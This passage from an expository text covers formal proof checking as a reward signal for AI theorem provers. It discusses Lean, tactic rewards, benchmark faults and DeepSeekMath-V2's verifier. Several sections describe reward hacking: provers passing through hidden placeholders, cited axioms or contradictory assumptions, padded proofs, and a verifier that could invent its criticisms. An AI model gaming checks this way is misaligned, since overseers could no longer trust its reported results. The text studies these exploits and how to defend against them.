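theorem mira (cost : Nat) (h : cost = 4 * 3) : 20 - cost = 8 := by
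  have h2 : cost = 12 := by omega
  omega
```

The top line states that if the pens cost 4 × 3 dollars, the change from 20 dollars is 8. The two lines below it are the proof, written as tactics, which are commands that prove a goal or reduce it to simpler ones. The tactic `omega` handles whole-number arithmetic. After each line, Lean reports the proof state, a list of the known facts and the remaining goals. The first line of the proof adds the fact that the cost is 12. The second proves the goal, and Lean accepts the proof because no goals remain.

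If the first line gave the cost as 14, Lean would report an error there. If the statement gave the change as 6, as Solution B does, the last line would fail, and so would any other tactic. Each tactic produces a detailed derivation, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference in it against the rules of Lean's logic.

Fluent writing does not affect this check, because the kernel checks only the derivation and ignores the comments. A policy can pad the proof with true but useless lines, such as a proof that the cost equals itself, and Lean will accept each one. But the whole proof passes only when no goals remain, and these lines do not change the goal. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that invented reasoning does little harm in formal proofs, since the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

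A sound checker also changes the effect of drawing more samples. On the hard problem in the earlier best-of-N example, rare wrong solutions with top scores held best-of-1,000 to 37% accuracy. A sound checker never accepts a wrong solution, however many samples the search draws, so drawing 1,000 samples yields a correct solution more than 99.9% of the time.

### Formal feedback in search

Lean can also guide a search before a proof is complete. In tactic-by-tactic tree search, the policy proposes several tactics for the current proof state, and Lean runs each one. The search drops the tactics that cause errors and continues from the proof states that the others produce.

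Lean checks whether a tactic is valid, but not whether it is useful, so proof searches often use a learned score to decide which state to extend next. A wrong score wastes computation but cannot make an invalid proof pass, because Lean checks the finished proof.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, combine the two signals in a search over proof plans. A language model suggests subgoals in ordinary language, and the prover, the policy that writes the proofs, makes several complete attempts for each one. A subgoal's value is a language model's rating of it plus the share of those attempts that Lean accepts. Monte Carlo tree search then extends the most promising plans. The table shows the results for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems in Lean:

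| Attempts per problem | Independent sampling (%) | Tree search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 82.4 | 84.2 |
| 64 | 83.3 | 85.6 |
| 128 | 83.9 | 86.3 |
| 256 | 84.7 | 87.1 |

When the search used only the language model's ratings, it solved 81.6% with 32 attempts, slightly less than independent sampling, so the benefit depended on Lean's feedback.

### Rewards for whole proofs and for single tactics

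The simplest way to train a prover is to reward it only when Lean accepts the whole proof. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) does this with 32 attempts per theorem. It trains only on theorems that 2 to 16 of 32 earlier attempts proved, which excludes theorems that give little or no signal.

Partial credit brings back some of the earlier risks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model on a staged reward from the verifier for Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. The reward reached 0.752 on training problems, but on validation problems it peaked at 0.581 and ended at 0.539. The paper describes this as consistent with overfitting. It also reports a check for policies that collect the staged reward without producing verified programs, since a sound checker guarantees only the final pass.

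Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use Lean as a step-level verifier during training:

1. The policy writes several complete proofs of a theorem.
2. Lean checks each proof, with a limit of 15 seconds, and reports where any errors occur.
3. If a proof passes, each of its tactics gets a reward of 1. If it fails, tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it get −0.1.
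4. GRPO gives every token an advantage based on whether the whole proof passed.
5. The first token of each tactic gets an extra advantage, equal to the tactic's reward minus the share of proofs in the group that passed.

The first token usually names the tactic, which determines how the proof continues. Suppose two of eight proofs pass. The advantages are then:

| Part of the proof | From the whole proof | From the tactic | Total at the first token |
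|---|---|---|---|
| Passing proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| Failed proof, before the first error | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| Failed proof, from the first error on | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

Sound and faulty tactics in a failed proof differ by only 0.05. This difference matters most when all eight proofs fail, because the whole-proof advantages are then zero. Sound tactics still get −0.05 and faulty ones −0.10, which provides a training signal that an ordinary pass/fail reward would not.

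In a passing proof, a valid but useless tactic gets the same reward as a necessary one. But the method doesn't add up rewards across tactics, so adding useless tactics cannot increase the credit of earlier steps. The time limit also discourages long proofs, and average proof length stayed stable during training. The researchers also tried summed returns, which made training unstable.

With 64 attempts per problem, the policy STP-Lean solved these shares of miniF2F and ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems:

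| Training reward | miniF2F (%) | ProofNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7 | 19.1 |
| Whole proofs only | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| Tactics only | 56.8 | 17.9 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 |

The 2.5-point gain on miniF2F is about six of its 244 test problems, and there was no gain on ProofNet. For a second policy, the combined reward added 0.6 and 0.8 points. These policies are also much weaker than Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, so it is unclear whether tactic rewards would help a stronger prover.

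### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. If Mira paid for a 12-dollar purchase with a 10-dollar note, one could prove in Lean that her change is 0, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems including duplicates. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, a program proved the fault, for example by finding a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so a prover can pass such a problem without doing the intended mathematics.

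Faulty statements can make provers' scores too low or too high. The researchers corrected 20 unprovable statements. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Other statements are too easy because they leave out part of the problem, and repairing these in ProofNet lowered the provers' scores.

The same thing has happened with a research problem, Erdős problem 124. An AI system called Aristotle proved a formal statement of the problem in Lean, but the statement was weaker than the question Erdős had intended. People noticed the mistake only when the system found a trivial proof.

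### Placeholders, axioms and software faults

A prover can also pass by assuming what it should prove. If a file contains the theorem as an axiom, a one-line proof that cites the axiom is formally valid. In the benchmark audit, 199 of the 398 proven faults were axioms in a single benchmark. Benchmark authors write the placeholder `sorry` where a proof is missing, which creates a similar risk because other code can then cite the unproved statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted` instead, which declares a statement without letting other code cite it. They also advise against allowing `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, because compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements.

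The best-documented exploit involves DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and a tactic called `apply?`. In Lean versions before 4.20, this tactic could leave a hidden placeholder in a proof without triggering the usual warning. DeepSeek's report described the problem, which affected at least three of the proofs the company had claimed for its provers.

Vamshi and Yang reran the 7-billion-parameter model on PutnamBench, a set of 659 problems from a university competition. They had Lean list the axioms that every accepted proof used, which reveals the placeholder even if the warning is missing.

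| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted | Left after the audit | Share removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31 |
| Independent sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43 |

Quadrupling the number of independent attempts produced one more valid solution and four more invalid ones. When the surrounding software accepts some invalid proofs, more samples can again make the set of accepted proofs worse. These numbers are small, however, and the researchers do not attribute the invalid proofs to the search procedure.

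The same audit found no hidden placeholders in accepted proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or a third prover, Kimina-Prover. This is evidence against the claim by Ammanamanchi and colleagues that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. A loophole is still dangerous in training because a policy that finds it even once gets a full reward.

Developers can close most of these gaps by using a patched version of Lean, listing the axioms behind each proof, and keeping the statement in a separate file that the prover cannot change. The comparator program then checks the finished proof against that statement and allows only a short list of axioms. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) describes a public registry that runs comparator and a similar tool, SafeVerify, and lets experts approve the statements.

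People still have to judge whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning. On 92 problems chosen for the benchmark audit, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known mismatches between the original wording and the Lean version, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

### Translating ordinary steps into Lean

Most solutions from language models are in ordinary language. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, check such solutions by translating them one step at a time:

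1. GPT-4o writes a Lean statement that would justify the step, or decides that the step needs no verification.
2. A prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, makes up to 16 attempts to prove the statement.
3. The step gets one of four labels: no verification needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved.
4. A small neural network turns the sequence of labels into a score for the solution.
5. The method combines this score with that of an ordinary PRM by weighted multiplication.

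The accuracy of choosing among five solutions on 500 MATH problems was:

| Policy | Majority voting (%) | *Math-Shepherd* PRM (%) | Lean labels alone (%) | Safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 | 58.1 | 55.1 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 34.7 | 33.0 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 39.3 | 49.7 | 48.2 | 52.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.9 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 80.4 |

The labels alone did worse than the PRM, but combining the two gave the best result for every policy. The labels lose much of the information in each step, because the network sees only which of four labels the step received and not the step's content.

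Translating the steps into Lean is the weak point. GPT-4o produced valid Lean for 30,809 of 43,652 steps, or 71% (the paper gives 72.2%). The prover proved 81.2% of these statements, which is 57% of all steps. A language model judged that 18.6% of the statements matched the original step poorly, so some proofs may support a different claim from the one in the solution.

A missing proof is also weak evidence of an error, because the translation may be faulty or the prover too weak. Of the proved steps, 56.7% belonged to solutions with the right final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps the prover could not prove.

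Liu and colleagues estimate that checking a step takes four to eight times as many model calls as scoring it with a PRM, which they suggest could make the method hard to use in reinforcement learning. A policy trained this way might also learn to fill its solutions with simple arithmetic that is easy to translate and prove.

### Training PRMs on labels from formal tools

Another approach uses formal tools only to label training data. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FoVer, a method in which language models write step-by-step solutions to formal problems and a program labels each step as right or wrong.

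Suppose the task is to derive C from three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. A model writes two steps:

- Since A is true and A implies B, B is true.
- Since B is true and A implies B, C is true.

For each step, the program Z3 looks for a case in which the cited facts are true and the conclusion is false. No such case exists for the first step. For the second step, A and B could be true and C false, so Z3 marks it as wrong. C does follow from the original premises, so a check of final answers would have missed that the step cites the wrong premise.

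The researchers collected 20,000 steps of formal logic labelled by Z3 and 20,000 steps of proofs for word problems labelled by Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Half of the steps were wrong. They fine-tuned two language models on these labels and tested them as PRMs on problems in ordinary language. In the table, AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a right step scores higher than a wrong one. The best-of-7 figures are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

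| Model | ProcessBench AUROC, before → after | Best-of-7 accuracy, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4 → 77.3 | 53.0 → 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9 → 85.8 | 64.8 → 66.2 |

The training improved error detection by about 10 points, but this again brought only a small gain in selection, of less than 2 points. It also helped on tasks unlike the training data. On three reasoning tasks about time, moving objects and sorting, the Llama-based PRM raised average accuracy from 74.0% to 80.0%.

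Exact labels can make a PRM too strict. In one solution, a step rounded 5.444… to 5.44, which did not affect the final answer. The untrained Llama model scored the step 1.00, and the FoVer version scored it 0.68.

These labels remove one source of error, but the trained PRM still predicts whether a step is correct rather than proving it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same distinction. Kamoi and colleagues tested their PRMs on fixed solutions and in best-of-7, which put little optimization pressure on the PRMs.

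### A verifier for proofs in ordinary language

DeepSeek took a different approach to proofs in November 2025, when it trained a language model to judge them without translating them into Lean. In Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Its training reward starts from its agreement with a human expert:

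1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

Under this reward, the verifier can earn full marks on a wrong proof by giving the right score and inventing the reasons for it. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier on expert ratings of the verifier's criticisms. It judges whether the reported problems exist and justify the score, and the researchers multiply the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the criticisms, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy. Because the verifier was trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, the rise may partly reflect that training rather than better criticisms.

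The policy learns to write a proof and then assess it. Apart from a format check, its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

The quality of the self-assessment depends on how close the policy's score is to the verifier's and on whether its criticisms are valid. A wrong proof receives a reward of up to 0.24 if the self-assessment accurately describes the flaws, and nothing if it labels the proof correct. However, a wrong proof can still receive the full reward if the verifier mistakenly accepts it.

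To keep the verifier ahead of the policy, Shao and colleagues had it review each new proof many times. If enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score passed the second check, the proof received that score as its label. If no review found a genuine problem, the proof received a 1. This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and they report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

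Repeated reviews help only if their mistakes differ. If each review independently has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 reviews will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But when none of the reviews can detect a certain kind of flaw, a proof with that flaw enters the training data as correct no matter how many reviews are run.

For the hardest problems, the model refined a pool of proofs until one passed all 64 reviews or the search reached 16 rounds. Human experts then graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These grades are evidence that the final proofs are correct, but the method does not guarantee that every proof it accepts is correct, as a sound checker does.

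### What formal checking now covers

By late 2026, AI systems could write formal proofs on a scale that had been impractical for people. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote the proof largely on its own in 11 days. The proof contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic, it uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a comparator confirmed that its statement of the theorem matches the one in Lean's mathematical library.

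That proof formalized a known argument. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, produced with Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude* (Voss, 2026) puts the Lean archive at 250,000 pages. *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that more than 175,000 modules passed formal checks, including checks by two independent verifiers. With a proof this long, people can read the statement closely and leave the derivation to the checker.

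Formal checking has also expanded in software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). One kind of proof shows that a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover longer inputs or show that the library returns the right results. Proving that the results are right would require a formal description of what each library should do.

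Many tasks have no such description. Developers can write exact rules for a few narrow tasks, as in the experiment with access policies, but not for judging whether medical advice suits a patient, an explanation is clear or a research question is worth pursuing. Even in mathematics, Liu and colleagues found geometry and combinatorics harder to express in Lean than algebra and number theory. When a model reasons in ordinary language before writing a Lean proof, the kernel checks the proof but not the reasoning.
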